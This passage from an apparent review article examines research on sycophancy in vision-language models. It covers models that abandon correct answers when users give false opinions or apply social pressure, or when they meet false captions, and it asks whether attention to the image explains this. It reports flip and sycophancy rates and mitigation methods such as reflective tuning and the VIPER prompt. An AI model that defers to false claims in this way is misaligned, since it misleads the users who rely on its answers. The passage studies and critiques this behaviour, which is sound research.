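Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, used still images and milder wording. In their single-turn prompts, the user gives an opinion after the question, such as "I think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure." They compared attention to the image and to the text with and without the opinion, and they give the results as ratios. They don't state which model they measured, how many prompts they used or at which position they read the attention weights.

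| Layer | Image attention, after ÷ before | Text attention, after ÷ before | Image ratio ÷ text ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.774 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.587 | 0.660 | 0.89 |

Attention to the image fell by a third at layer 5 and by 41% at layer 10. Attention to the text also fell, by 23% and 34%, so most of the drop was common to both. Relative to the text, attention to the image fell by about 14% at layer 5 and 11% at layer 10. The difference in Pi and colleagues' figures is therefore slightly smaller at layer 10, although they state that it is larger in deeper layers.

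The figures for image and text both fell. If the two together make up nearly all the attention, the figure for text cannot include the opinion, and the missing attention must have gone there. The opinion would then have received between 23% and 33% of the total at layer 5 and between 34% and 41% at layer 10, a large share for a sentence of about a dozen words.

In a single attention head, dilution would lower both ratios equally. Averages over heads can behave differently. In the earlier example, dilution alone lowered the image-to-question ratio from 1.5 to 1.36, a loss of 9%. A relative loss of 11% to 14% is not much larger. The image may well have lost additional attention, but these two pairs of numbers are weak evidence for it.

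The attention ratios that Pi and colleagues report only compare prompts that contain an opinion with prompts that don't. Their behavioural tests had most of what they needed for a matched control, because they include the same sentence with the correct answer and with the wrong one. For a yes/no question, these differ in one word. Comparing attention under those two prompts would have kept the length, position and tone of the opinion the same.

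### Images compared with written descriptions

Pi and colleagues also asked whether models accept a false claim more easily when the evidence against it is a picture than when it is text. For questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects, they replaced each picture with a short description that contained the answer. If the question was whether a boy's shirt was blue, the description mentioned a boy in a blue shirt.

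The flip rate measures how often the model's answer differs from the one it gives when the user offers no opinion. It covers six kinds of user comment, some of which are correct, so it reflects how easily a user can change the model's answer rather than deference alone.

| Model | Flip rate with image | Flip rate with description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 15.6% | 5.0% |
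| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7% | 2.1% |

Pi and colleagues call this difference the sycophantic modality gap. They suggest that training mostly on text leaves the models less confident about what an image shows.

The descriptions also made the questions easier, since they stated the relevant fact and left out everything else in the picture. With no opinion added, InternVL2-Llama3-76B scored 795 out of 800 with the descriptions and 683 with the images. Higher confidence in the correct answer should make a model less likely to change it, whether the evidence is text or an image.

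GPT-4o is the best evidence that ease is not the whole explanation. Its scores without an opinion were almost the same with images (677) and descriptions (690), yet its answers changed more often with images. One exception to the pattern is InternVL2-8B, whose score fell to 313 with images and 128 with descriptions when the user simply told it that its correct answer was wrong.

To test the role of confidence, Pi and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images on a wider set of questions. At one sixteenth of the original resolution, the flip rate rose from 18.6% to 22.3% for LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B, from 19.5% to 22.2% for InternVL2-8B, and from 11.1% to 12.5% for InternVL2-Llama3-76B. At one quarter, it rose from 11.0% to 12.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B and hardly changed for Qwen2-VL-72B.

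The effect is small but goes in the same direction in every model. It suggests that a model can defer to a false claim without its attention shifting, because an unclear image of an object provides weaker evidence against what the user says about it. Pi and colleagues did not measure attention at different resolutions, so we can't tell whether attention also fell.

### Training models to question the user's opinion

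A model that defers less may have learned to ignore the user, so Pi and colleagues measured two rates. The sycophancy rate is how often a model that first answered correctly changes to a wrong answer after the user gives a wrong opinion. The correction rate is how often a model that first answered wrongly accepts a correct opinion from the user.

They compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give the right answer despite a misleading opinion, with a method they call Sycophantic Reflective Tuning. The second method trains the model on about 30,000 examples to answer in three steps:

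1. Describe the image in words.
2. Consider whether the user's comment is misleading or a valid correction.
3. Give a final answer based on the first two steps.

| Model | Training | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Reflective tuning | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 19.3% | 41.7% |
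| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Reflective tuning | 6.6% | 25.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both models less likely to accept corrections. Reflective tuning worked much better for Qwen2-VL-7B, which kept most of its tendency to accept them. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost about two fifths of that tendency, so its sycophancy rate probably fell partly because it became less responsive to users in general.

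The second step seems to preserve corrections more than it prevents deference. When Pi and colleagues left it out of the training, the sycophancy rate of Qwen2-VL-7B was even lower, at 1.6%, but its correction rate dropped to 10.2%. Asking the untrained model to follow the steps raised its sycophancy rate to 35.1%. Because the steps make answers longer, a run of 1,200 questions took 7 minutes 39 seconds with them and 2 minutes 9 seconds without them.

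The first step describes the image in words, which fits the idea that models rely more on text. It doesn't show that the trained model attends more to the image. The model can then take the answer from its own description, so attention to the image at the final answer could be lower than before.

### Social pressure on medical models

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigate Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images. When a model answered correctly, they repeated the question with one of seven kinds of pressure, most of which contain no claim about the image, and counted any change of answer. The table gives the average rates they report.

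| Kind of pressure | What the prompt does | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert correction | An expert rebukes the model and demands a correction | 60.4% |
| Authority | A superior orders the model to change its answer | 58.8% |
| Social consensus | The user says that nobody else chose this answer | 58.8% |
| Emotional | A frightened user begs the model to reconsider | 57.7% |
| Ethical or economic | The user warns of disastrous consequences | 55.8% |
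| Technological doubt | The user suggests that the image is damaged | 55.7% |
| Mimicry | The user steers the model towards a named option | 54.4% |

Only mimicry names an alternative answer, so with the other six a model can change its answer but can't defer to a false claim in the sense used here. The rates are also higher than they would be for a random sample of questions, because Guo and colleagues chose 70% of the questions from those on which models had often changed their answers.

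The attention analysis separates tokens that carry evidence, such as the image and medical terms, from words that only apply pressure. It adds up attention from all positions in the prompt, not just the last one. Pressure moved attention towards the pressure words, mainly in layers 10 to 25, and the paper concludes that models attend less to the evidence as a result.

The tabulated figures cover only attention to the pressure words, so they don't show how much attention the image lost. Averaged over the expert, emotional, social and ethical prompts, the measure rose from 0.045 without pressure to 0.074 with it. But a prompt without pressure contains no pressure words, so the first number should be zero. The measure must therefore include something else, and the rise of 0.029 can't be read as attention that the pressure took from the image.

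The rise was also smaller for mimicry, from 0.046 to 0.060. Mimicry is the closest of the seven to a false claim, so the result gives little reason to think that a specific wrong answer attracts more attention than a rebuke or a plea.

Guo and colleagues report one figure that dilution is less likely to explain. They found a cosine similarity of 0.52 between the attention patterns with and without pressure, where 1 means the same pattern. If they calculated it only over tokens that appear in both prompts, dilution within a single head would not affect it, so the low value suggests that attention among those tokens did change. If they included the pressure words, adding those words could have lowered the cosine by itself.

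### What VIPER changed

The same study proposes a prompt called VIPER (Visual Information Purification for Evidence-based Response). It tells the model to act first as a filter, picking out the medical question and ignoring criticism, orders and emotional appeals. It then tells the model to answer as a medical expert from the image alone. The model does both steps in one response.

With VIPER, the cosine similarity to attention without pressure was 0.89, and answers changed 15.4 percentage points less often on average. The next table compares VIPER with three other prompts. The attention figures are averages over the same four kinds of pressure as before, and the last column gives the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct under pressure.

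| Prompt added under pressure | Attention measure for pressure words | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | – |
| Reason step by step | 0.054 | 24.5% |
| List the visual clues | 0.053 | 24.9% |
| Act as an independent medical AI | 0.057 | 35.8% |
| VIPER | 0.053 | 40.6% |

All four prompts reduced attention to the pressure words by a similar amount but kept very different numbers of correct answers. Listing visual clues reduced this attention as much as VIPER did but kept far fewer correct answers. The independent role left the most attention on the pressure words and had the second-best result. Lower attention to the pressure words therefore cannot explain why VIPER worked better than the other prompts.

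Dilution could explain the similar attention figures, because each of these prompts adds instructions, which take attention from the pressure words. The study would have needed to test a filler text as long as VIPER to rule this out.

The exact figures in the behavioural results also need caution. On the main set of questions, roughly 43% of correct answers survived pressure with no added prompt, more than the 40.6% that survived with VIPER, so the two tests probably used different questions. According to the study's text, VIPER resists mimicry better than any other kind of pressure, with 75.9% of answers kept, but the table puts mimicry last, with 21.2%.

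### Where in the network the shift appears

The shift appeared at different depths in the three studies. In the instruction-tuned models that Sethuraman and colleagues tested, attention to the video hardly changed in the first six layers and fell most in the final layers. Pi and colleagues found that attention to the image had fallen by a third by layer 5. Guo and colleagues found that attention to pressure words rose most in layers 10 to 25.

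Some of this disagreement may come from the different measures used. Pi and colleagues report proportions, while Sethuraman and colleagues report percentage points of all attention. If an image received only 6% of the attention at layer 5, losing a third of that would be a two-point drop, which would look close to zero beside a 15-point drop at the last layer. The models may also differ, and layer 10 is relatively deeper in a model with fewer layers.

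Dilution would also produce a shift that grows with depth. For a 24-token claim in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the earlier estimate was that the visual share would drop by one point in the first two layers and five in the last two. A drop in the later layers is therefore not a sign that the model has compared the claim with the image and rejected the image.

The effect of a fall in attention to the image depends on the layer where it occurs. In the knockout experiments by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, most of the necessary image information reached the answer through the question tokens, which collected it in the lower layers. If the Qwen models work similarly, a fall in the late layers at the last position would weaken a connection that contributes little to the answer. The early fall that Pi and colleagues report could do more damage if it also affects the question tokens.

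A fall in attention to the whole image also may not reflect how attention to the disputed object changes. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests prompts that ask about an absent object resembling something visible in the picture. It measured attention to the region of the real object in 50 pairs of prompts about the same images. Under prompts with a false premise and a confusable object, attention to that region per reasoning token was 93.1% of its level under the comparison prompts. At the answer, it was 17.4% higher than under the comparison prompts. The false-premise prompts led to longer reasoning, which spread attention over more tokens, but the model continued to attend to the object that contradicted the premise.

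## Whether low attention to the image predicts deference

Few studies test whether a model defers on the items where it attends least to the image. The study that introduced MM-SY, for example, compares trained models instead. Basavaraj and Chandel ran the most direct test, recording attention and answers for the same 2,000 items in four open models.

### Captions that differ in one word

Each item pairs a photograph with a question about an object ("What animal is shown in the image?"), an attribute such as colour, or the relative position of two things. The false caption replaces the right answer with a close alternative, such as another animal, a similar colour or the opposite preposition ("under" for "on"). The prompt contains the image, then the caption under the heading "Retrieved documents:", then the question.

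Basavaraj and Chandel measure the visual share at the last prompt token, leaving out the tokens before the image. The prompts are nearly identical, so dilution can explain little of any difference in that share.

Their sign convention is easy to misread. They report:

shift = visual share with the true caption − visual share with the false caption

A negative shift therefore means more attention to the image when the caption is false. The table reverses the sign, so a positive number there means that attention to the image rises. "Late layers" are roughly the last third of the model's layers, and the last column comes from a regression explained below.

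| Model | Answers that follow the false caption | Change in visual share, late layers | Change, all layers | AUROC of a low visual share | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 35% | +0.038 | +0.012 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47% | +0.039 | +0.013 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 62% | +0.011 | +0.006 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 70% | −0.010 | −0.005 | 0.77 | 1.32 |

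Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only commercial model in the study, followed the false text about as often as InternVL3 (33.8%), and its accuracy fell from 96.8% with true captions to 60.2% with false ones. The attention analysis covers only the open models.

### Attention to the image rises in three of the four models

The image's share of attention was higher with the false caption than with the true one in InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, and slightly higher in LLaVA-1.6. Sethuraman and colleagues instead found a fall when they compared a false claim with a neutral question. In InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, the late layers rose by about 0.038. They make up a third of the layers, so this adds about 0.013 to the average over all layers, which is nearly all of the overall rise.

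Basavaraj and Chandel conclude that these models attend to the image more when the sources disagree. But their measure leaves out the opening tokens, so the image's share could rise without any increase in attention to the image. Suppose that with the true caption the opening tokens receive 0.70 of all attention, the image 0.18 and the later text 0.12. If 0.02 moves from the later text to the opening tokens when the sources disagree, the image's share of image-plus-text attention rises from 0.60 to 0.64, although the image still receives 0.18 of all attention. Such a shift is plausible because a model can copy its answer from a true caption and may attend strongly to the word it copies.

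Visual sinks are a less likely explanation, at least in InternVL3-8B, where they are very weak. Whichever explanation is right, attention to the image was no lower with false captions than with true ones in three of these four models.

### A low visual share still goes with following the text

Among the items with false captions, answers that followed the text tended to have a lower visual share than answers that didn't. Qwen2-VL's AUROC of 0.77 means that if we compare one answer of each kind, the one that followed the text has the lower share 77% of the time. All four models show the same pattern, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.77.

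This is compatible with a rise in average attention, as six invented items show:

| Item | Visual share, true caption | Visual share, false caption | Answer with the false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Follows the text |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.38 | Follows the text |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | Follows the text |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.36 | Follows the image |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.43 | Follows the image |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.51 | Follows the image |

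The share of attention on the image rises on every item, by 0.04 on average. But when each answer that follows the text is paired with each answer that follows the image, the one that follows the text has the lower share in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

In this example, the shares with the true caption predict the answers just as well, also with an AUROC of 0.78. The items already differed with the true caption, so the false caption did not cause those differences. Basavaraj and Chandel give the AUROC only for the share with the false caption, so the same could be true of their data. The attention hypothesis concerns a change in attention, so the natural test would be whether the share fell, or rose least, on the items where the answer follows the text. Their paired measurements would allow this test.

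The AUROC also uses the share averaged over all layers, whereas the shift is largest in the late layers, so the two results partly concern different layers. The comparison group probably also includes some unrelated mistakes, because it contains 65% of InternVL3's answers, but the model answered only 54% of these items correctly.

### What an AUROC of 0.77 is worth in practice

A developer might want to use low visual share as a warning that a model is repeating false text. If the shares in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.77 allows the following trade-offs:

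| Answers that follow false text and trigger a warning | Other answers that trigger a warning |
|---|---|
| 41% | 10% |
| 80% | 42% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers follow false text. At the more sensitive setting, the detector would catch 40 of them but also flag about 400 of the other 950, so only one warning in eleven would be right. The detector might do worse in real use, because the AUROC comes only from items with false captions. In three of the models, the visual share is slightly lower when the caption is true, so a fixed threshold would flag somewhat more of those answers.

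Basavaraj and Chandel also tested a check that doesn't use attention. The model answers each question with and without the caption, and declines to answer if the two answers differ. With false captions, this raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 44% to 82% on the 52% of questions it still answered. Using the image-only answer whenever the two differed raised accuracy by 19 to 44 points across the four models. But when the caption was true and the image was heavily blurred, the same rule lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 points, because it replaced mostly correct answers with guesses from an unreadable image.

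### Following the text or preferring an answer

A model that answers "dog" for a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog may be following the caption, or it may tend to answer "dog" anyway. The reversed pairs are meant to distinguish these explanations, because the partner item shows a dog with a caption about a cat. The table gives the percentages for 816 pairs.

| Model | Text both times | Image both times | Same answer both times |
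|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15 | 52 | 33 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18 | 47 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41 | 19 | 41 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 56 | 16 | 28 |

Basavaraj and Chandel attribute the last column to a preference for certain concepts and say that a test in one direction would have counted all these cases as following the text. But only one of the two answers in each of these pairs agrees with the text, so that test would have counted half of them.

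A model can also give the same answer twice without preferring it. If the picture of the dog is clear and the picture of the cat is poor, a model that relies on captions only when the picture is unclear will answer "dog" both times. Chance could also produce many such pairs. InternVL3 followed the text in about 32% of the answers in these pairs. If it had done so at random, 43% of the pairs would have had the same answer twice, more than the 33% observed. The other three models also gave the same answer twice less often than expected by chance. The totals are therefore weak evidence of concept preference. Stronger evidence would be models choosing the same concept over many different alternatives.

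Better evidence comes from Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, who tested eleven open models on images that contradict common expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The prompt contains no false claim. They measured how strongly each model preferred the expected answer when it had no image, then degraded the images with blur and noise and fitted:

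logit P(image wins) = a·log τ − b·π + c

Here "image wins" means the model gives the answer the image supports, τ is the clarity of the image, and π is the model's preference without an image. Both a and b were clearly above zero in ten of the eleven models. In three LLaVA models, adding words that strengthened or weakened the preference also moved the answers in the predicted direction, so the preference affects what the model answers.

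But the two factors together predicted individual answers only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.71. If false captions work similarly, concept preference is unlikely to explain the whole correlation between attention and answers. To explain even part of it, concept preference would also have to lower the visual share, perhaps because a preferred word in the caption attracts more attention.

### How much weight each source gets

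A model that follows a false caption may give text too much weight. Or it may weigh both sources sensibly, and the caption may just be stronger evidence than the picture. To distinguish these cases, Basavaraj and Chandel measured the log-odds of the caption's answer against the image's answer under four conditions: with the image alone, with the false caption and a blank grey image, with neither, and with both. They subtracted the value for "neither" from the other three and fitted:

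y = w_I·x_I + w_T·x_T

x_I is the evidence from the image alone, x_T is the evidence from the caption alone, and y is the result with both. An ideal observer who treats the two as independent evidence would add them up, so both weights would be 1. The fit includes blurred images and corrects for measurement noise, which would otherwise pull the weights towards zero.

InternVL3's weights were 0.90 for the image and 0.61 for the text, and LLaVA-1.6's were 0.63 and 0.78. Suppose the image alone contributes −3 to the log-odds of the false answer and the caption contributes +4. With ideal weights of 1, the sum is +1, which gives the false answer a probability of 73%. The probability is 44% with InternVL3's weights and 77% with LLaVA-1.6's. The first table shows the ratio of each model's text weight to its image weight. A ratio above 1 means that the model overweights text relative to its own evidence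 from the image.

Qwen2-VL has a ratio of 0.94, so it weights the image slightly more than the text, but it still followed the false caption in 47% of its answers. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) explain in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* that a model can weight visual evidence more heavily and still follow the text if the text is the stronger evidence. They degraded images with blur and passages with random words, and fitted a similar equation to cases where at most one source was degraded. On new examples with both degraded, the equation explained 80–86% of the variance in three models' preferences and 69% in a fourth's, without using attention. A rule that always follows the more confident source explained 45–61%.

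The weights partly match the attention results. The two models with ratios below 1 had the largest rises in visual share, and the model with the highest ratio was the only one whose share fell. With only four models, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that attention reflects which source a model is using.

### Hard images and mixed questions

A hard image, like the blurred pineapple, might both lower attention and encourage deference, without one causing the other. *MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that image difficulty matters. The researchers gave seven open models multiple-choice questions that only the image could answer, then added a caption that was true but didn't contain the answer. The caption made the models give wrong answers to 3.4% to 13.6% of the questions each had answered correctly from the image alone.

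Using the image alone, they calculated a margin for each question, the model's score for the right option minus its score for the best wrong one. A small margin predicted which answers would change, with an AUROC of 0.87 on their main dataset and 0.92 on another. The caption can't have affected the margin, because the model hadn't received it yet. Lowering the image resolution also made the same model more likely to change its answers.

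These AUROCs are higher than the 0.69 to 0.77 for visual share, although the captions were irrelevant rather than false and most of the models were different. They are also much higher than the AUROCs that Vankadaru and DuTell found for image clarity and expectation together. The two results may still be consistent, because Vankadaru and DuTell measure clarity by the amount of blur or noise, which doesn't account for how hard the picture is, whereas the margin reflects how well the model can answer from that particular picture.

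Basavaraj and Chandel can already test this explanation because they measured each model's preference from the image alone. If visual share still predicted the answers among items with similar image-only preferences, difficulty could not be the whole explanation.

Combining different kinds of question could also produce the correlation. The study uses both ordinary photo captions and template sentences, which may differ in length. If one kind of question came with more text, dilution would lower its visual share. If models also followed the text more often on that kind of question, a low share would predict deference overall, even if it predicted nothing within each kind. Computing the AUROC separately for each kind of question would test for this.

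### Attention that follows the decision

Low attention to the image in the later layers might instead be a result of the decision. Once the vector at the last position favours the caption's answer, its queries may match the caption's words better, which would lower the share of attention that goes to the image.

Vankadaru and DuTell traced when the decisive evidence from an image reaches the last position. They ran a model on a colour image and replaced its internal vectors with those from a greyscale copy, one band of layers at a time. This changed the answer only at the image tokens in the early layers, and mainly at the last position in the late layers. The crossover came between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, and at 57% in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which is the LLaVA-1.6 model from the caption study. In the caption study, the model's final choice was already predictable at 62.5%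 of depth, with an AUROC of 0.80.

The late layers in the caption study begin at about 67% of depth. In LLaVA-1.6, at least, much of the attention measured there probably comes after the evidence has arrived, though it may still affect the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell disabled the 20 heads that contributed most to the image's answer, most of which lie after the crossover in the typical model. This changed 4% to 25% of the answers that followed the image in seven of eight model designs. In Qwen2.5-VL, the crossover comes at 73% of depth, so late attention in the related Qwen2-VL may still be collecting evidence.

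*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy towards users described by a persona. One head in layer 26 showed the largest shift in attention over the prompt, but removing it barely changed the model's output. Its attention apparently responded to a state that earlier layers had already produced.

The AUROC in the caption study averages over all layers, so it can't show how much of the correlation arises after the decision. A separate AUROC for each layer would help. If the visual share in the first half of the network predicted the answer, attention after the decision would be unlikely to explain the correlation.

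### Other tests on individual answers

Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *C3PO*, compared correct and incorrect answers from models that take text, audio and images. Some of their items contain a contradiction, and others spread the necessary information over several inputs. They measured how evenly attention in the middle layers was divided:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of attention on text, audio or images. H is zero if one input receives everything, and 1.58 if all three receive the same. It was higher for correct answers in five of six comparisons, covering three models and both kinds of item. Most of the models they examined gave text about 90% of their attention, so a higher H usually means less attention to text.

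The difference was 0.43 standard deviations for contradictory items and 0.21 for the others. If the values are normally distributed, 0.43 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, so the relationship is weaker than in the caption study. The items come from 25 templates that vary greatly in difficulty and in the inputs they include, which could produce some of the difference. None of the contradictions is a user's claim about an image.

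Attention predicts correctness poorly when there is no false text. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether answers are more reliable when attention is concentrated on one part of the image. Across 3,090 answers from three models, the correlation between correctness and the spread of attention was −0.01. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model reached an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 for one trained on a single hidden state. These tests concern where in the image a model attends, not how much attention the image gets, so they don't contradict the caption study. But they suggest that a developer with access to a model's hidden states can judge correctness better from those than from attention weights.

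### Documents, users and 4-bit models

In the caption study, the false claim comes from a document, not from the user. Training that rewards agreement with users might have little effect on such prompts, so attention could behave differently when a user makes the claim. Models also follow false descriptions from users. *Same evidence, different judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the false text as the user's description and told three models to answer from the image. When the image came first, the models chose the answer that matched it only 24–41% of the time on one dataset and 62–70% on another. The paper did not measure how attention predicted individual answers.

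The order of the image and the text also matters. Moving the image after the false description raised the share of answers that followed the image by 12 to 28 points. Deng and colleagues found the opposite in Phi3.5, but in their test the instructions moved with the text. Li and colleagues repeated that test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Moving the image last lowered the share by 28.6 points when the instructions moved too, but raised it by 9.5 points when they stayed in place. The caption study always puts the image first, so its AUROCs may not hold for other layouts. If the caption came first, the study's visual share would leave it out.

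Basavaraj and Chandel also compressed the three larger models' weights to 4 bits and did not compare them with uncompressed versions. The compression is unlikely to have created the rise in attention, since it was the same for true and false captions, but it could have made the rise larger or smaller. LLaVA-0.5B, the only uncompressed model, was also by far the smallest and the only one whose attention to the image fell, so the study can't show whether its size, its training or the lack of compression explains the difference.

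## Whether models look away from the image when they get it wrong

Most research on attention and wrong answers studies objects that models invent, such as a clock in a description of a room without one. The prompts in this research contain no false claim. It is still an indirect test of the attention hypothesis, because if low attention to the image generally went with wrong answers, it should also go with invented objects.

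The studies have similar designs. A model, usually LLaVA-1.5-7B, describes photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled objects of 80 kinds. A program called CHAIR compares the objects in the description with those labels and classes each mention as real or invented. The researchers then compare the model's attention to the image for the two kinds of mention. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label the mentions because CHAIR often missed words or flagged too many. Such errors make any true difference in attention look smaller.

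### How position in the description can reverse the result

*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports what the attention hypothesis predicts. In every model tested, the image's share of attention fell as descriptions went on. Invented objects were markedly more common among the 30% of tokens with the lowest share than among the rest.

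However, attention to the image falls as a description goes on, even for real objects, and models tend to invent objects late in the description. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) showed that these two facts alone can make average attention lower for invented objects. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 photographs. For each object it mentioned, they averaged the attention on the 20 most-attended image tokens over all heads in layers 5 to 18. Across all mentions, real objects received more attention than invented ones. But when mentions at the same position in the description were compared, invented objects received as much attention or more at most positions.

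Both results can be true because the overall average weights each position by how often a mention occurs there:

average attention for real objects = Σₜ p(t | real) × (average attention for real objects at position t)

The same formula applies to invented objects, but with different weights. An invented example with only two positions shows the effect:

| | Early | Late | All mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
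| Share of real mentions | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of invented mentions | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Attention for real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Attention for invented objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Invented objects get more attention at both positions, but their overall average is lower because most of them come late. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Repetition adds a second distortion. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions the object again, and it repeats real objects more often than invented ones. Suppose that late in the description, attention to the image is 0.14 for first mentions and 0.08 for repeats, whether or not the object is real. If a third of the late real mentions and two thirds of the late invented ones are first mentions, the averages are 0.10 and 0.12, as in the table. Repetition alone would then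 explain the higher attention for invented objects. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared.

Li and colleagues pooled mentions from all positions, so their result doesn't show that low attention marks invented objects. Zohrabi and colleagues measured attention to the 20 most-attended image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, which can include visual sinks, so attention to the informative part of the image might still differ between real and invented objects.

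They also built a detector that combines a word's position and whether it is a repeat with the attention of each head and the model's confidence. They used it to clean up descriptions in three ways, after which an average of 19.4% still contained an invented object. The figure was 22.0% without the per-head attention data and 36.1% without position and repetition, so attention helped somewhat, but position and repetition helped much more.

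### Studies that find no difference in total attention

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied deeper layers of the same model in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. When the model named an object while describing 500 COCO photographs, its attention to the image was highest in layers 20 to 27. In those layers, attention to the image was similar for real and invented objects. If pooling positions had the same effect here as in Zohrabi and colleagues' data, attention should have been higher for real objects. The difference in layers may explain why it was not.

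Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens to examine the image tokens that the model attended to. This method applies the model's final output step to a token's vector to find the word or word fragment it most resembles. When the model correctly named a suitcase, the tokens it attended to produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a mobile phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground, and the tokens there did not produce "phone".

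They also masked the most-attended regions and had the model describe the photograph again. Some invented objects disappeared, such as a bowl that the model had apparently seen in a round, ceramic-looking area. Others, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one, stayed while the model's attention moved elsewhere. About twice as many disappeared as stayed, which suggests that many invented objects come from misreading the image rather than ignoring it. The ratio is approximate, though, because a new description can omit an object for other reasons. Masking random regions of the same size would show how often that happens.

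Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, compared layers within a single wrong answer. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The correct answer was no, but the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.58. Attention to the image stayed high in the middle layers, where "yes" overtook "no", and peaked at the layer that emitted the wrong answer. In this one example, the model clearly got the answer wrong without looking away from the image.

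Their larger test used questions from the MME benchmark that the model had answered wrongly. They read off the answer each layer would have given. The layer with the most attention to the image gave the right answer in only 7.7% of cases. They also measured how sharply attention varies between neighbouring patches:

E = (1/H) Σₕ ‖Δ ∗ Aₕ‖

Aₕ is head h's attention to the image, arranged as a grid. The operation Δ compares each patch with its neighbours, and the double bars denote the overall size of the differences. The layer with the lowest E gave the right answer in 43% of cases.

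This evidence is weaker than it looks. MME questions have yes/no answers, and the model got all of these wrong, so a layer that chose between yes and no at random would be right half the time. E also doubles if every weight doubles, so the layer with the lowest E may be one with little attention to the image. Above all, the test compares layers within wrong answers, not wrong answers with right ones.

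A null result also comes from a different kind of model, the diffusion vision-language model, which starts with a fully masked answer and fills in the words over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, measured attention in three layers of LaViDa-LLaDA at the step where it settled on each object word. The average attention per image token was 0.0005 for both real and invented objects. The entropy, which measures how widely attention spreads, was 4.40 for real objects and 4.41 for invented ones. Rounding to 0.0005 could hide a difference of about a fifth, but they found no statistically distinguishable difference. They caution that averaging over the whole image may be too coarse to detect a local difference.

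Timing was more informative. In two diffusion models, invented objects settled 22 to 26 steps later than real ones, out of 128 steps. The step at which an object settled was enough on its own to distinguish invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of 0.70 in one model and 0.67 in the other.

### Reading image and sink attention head by head

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contradicts these null results. In more than 4,000 object mentions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image, averaged over all heads and layers, was about 1.4 standard deviations lower for invented objects than for real ones. The table shows how well this average and other signals distinguished the two.

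| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention to the opening token, averaged over all heads | 0.504 |
| The model's confidence in the word | 0.704 |
| Attention to the image, averaged over all heads | 0.811 |
| Best single head | 0.826 |
| Best single layer | 0.897 |
| Image and opening-token attention of every head, plus confidence | 0.935 |

The opening token is the text sink. For invented objects, attention to it rises in 455 heads and falls in the other 569. These changes cancel out, so the average across heads is useless as a signal. A detector that learns a separate weight for each head can use both the increases and the decreases. Trained separately for each of six models, it reached an AUROC of 0.927 to 0.939.

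Position and object category alone scored 0.794, almost as high as average attention to the image. Yang and colleagues report that these factors do not explain the gap in attention, and their full detector still scored 0.882 when they compared mentions of the same category at similar positions. Repetition is also unlikely to explain the gap. Models repeat real objects more often and attend less to the image when they repeat an object, so repetition should have made the gap smaller.

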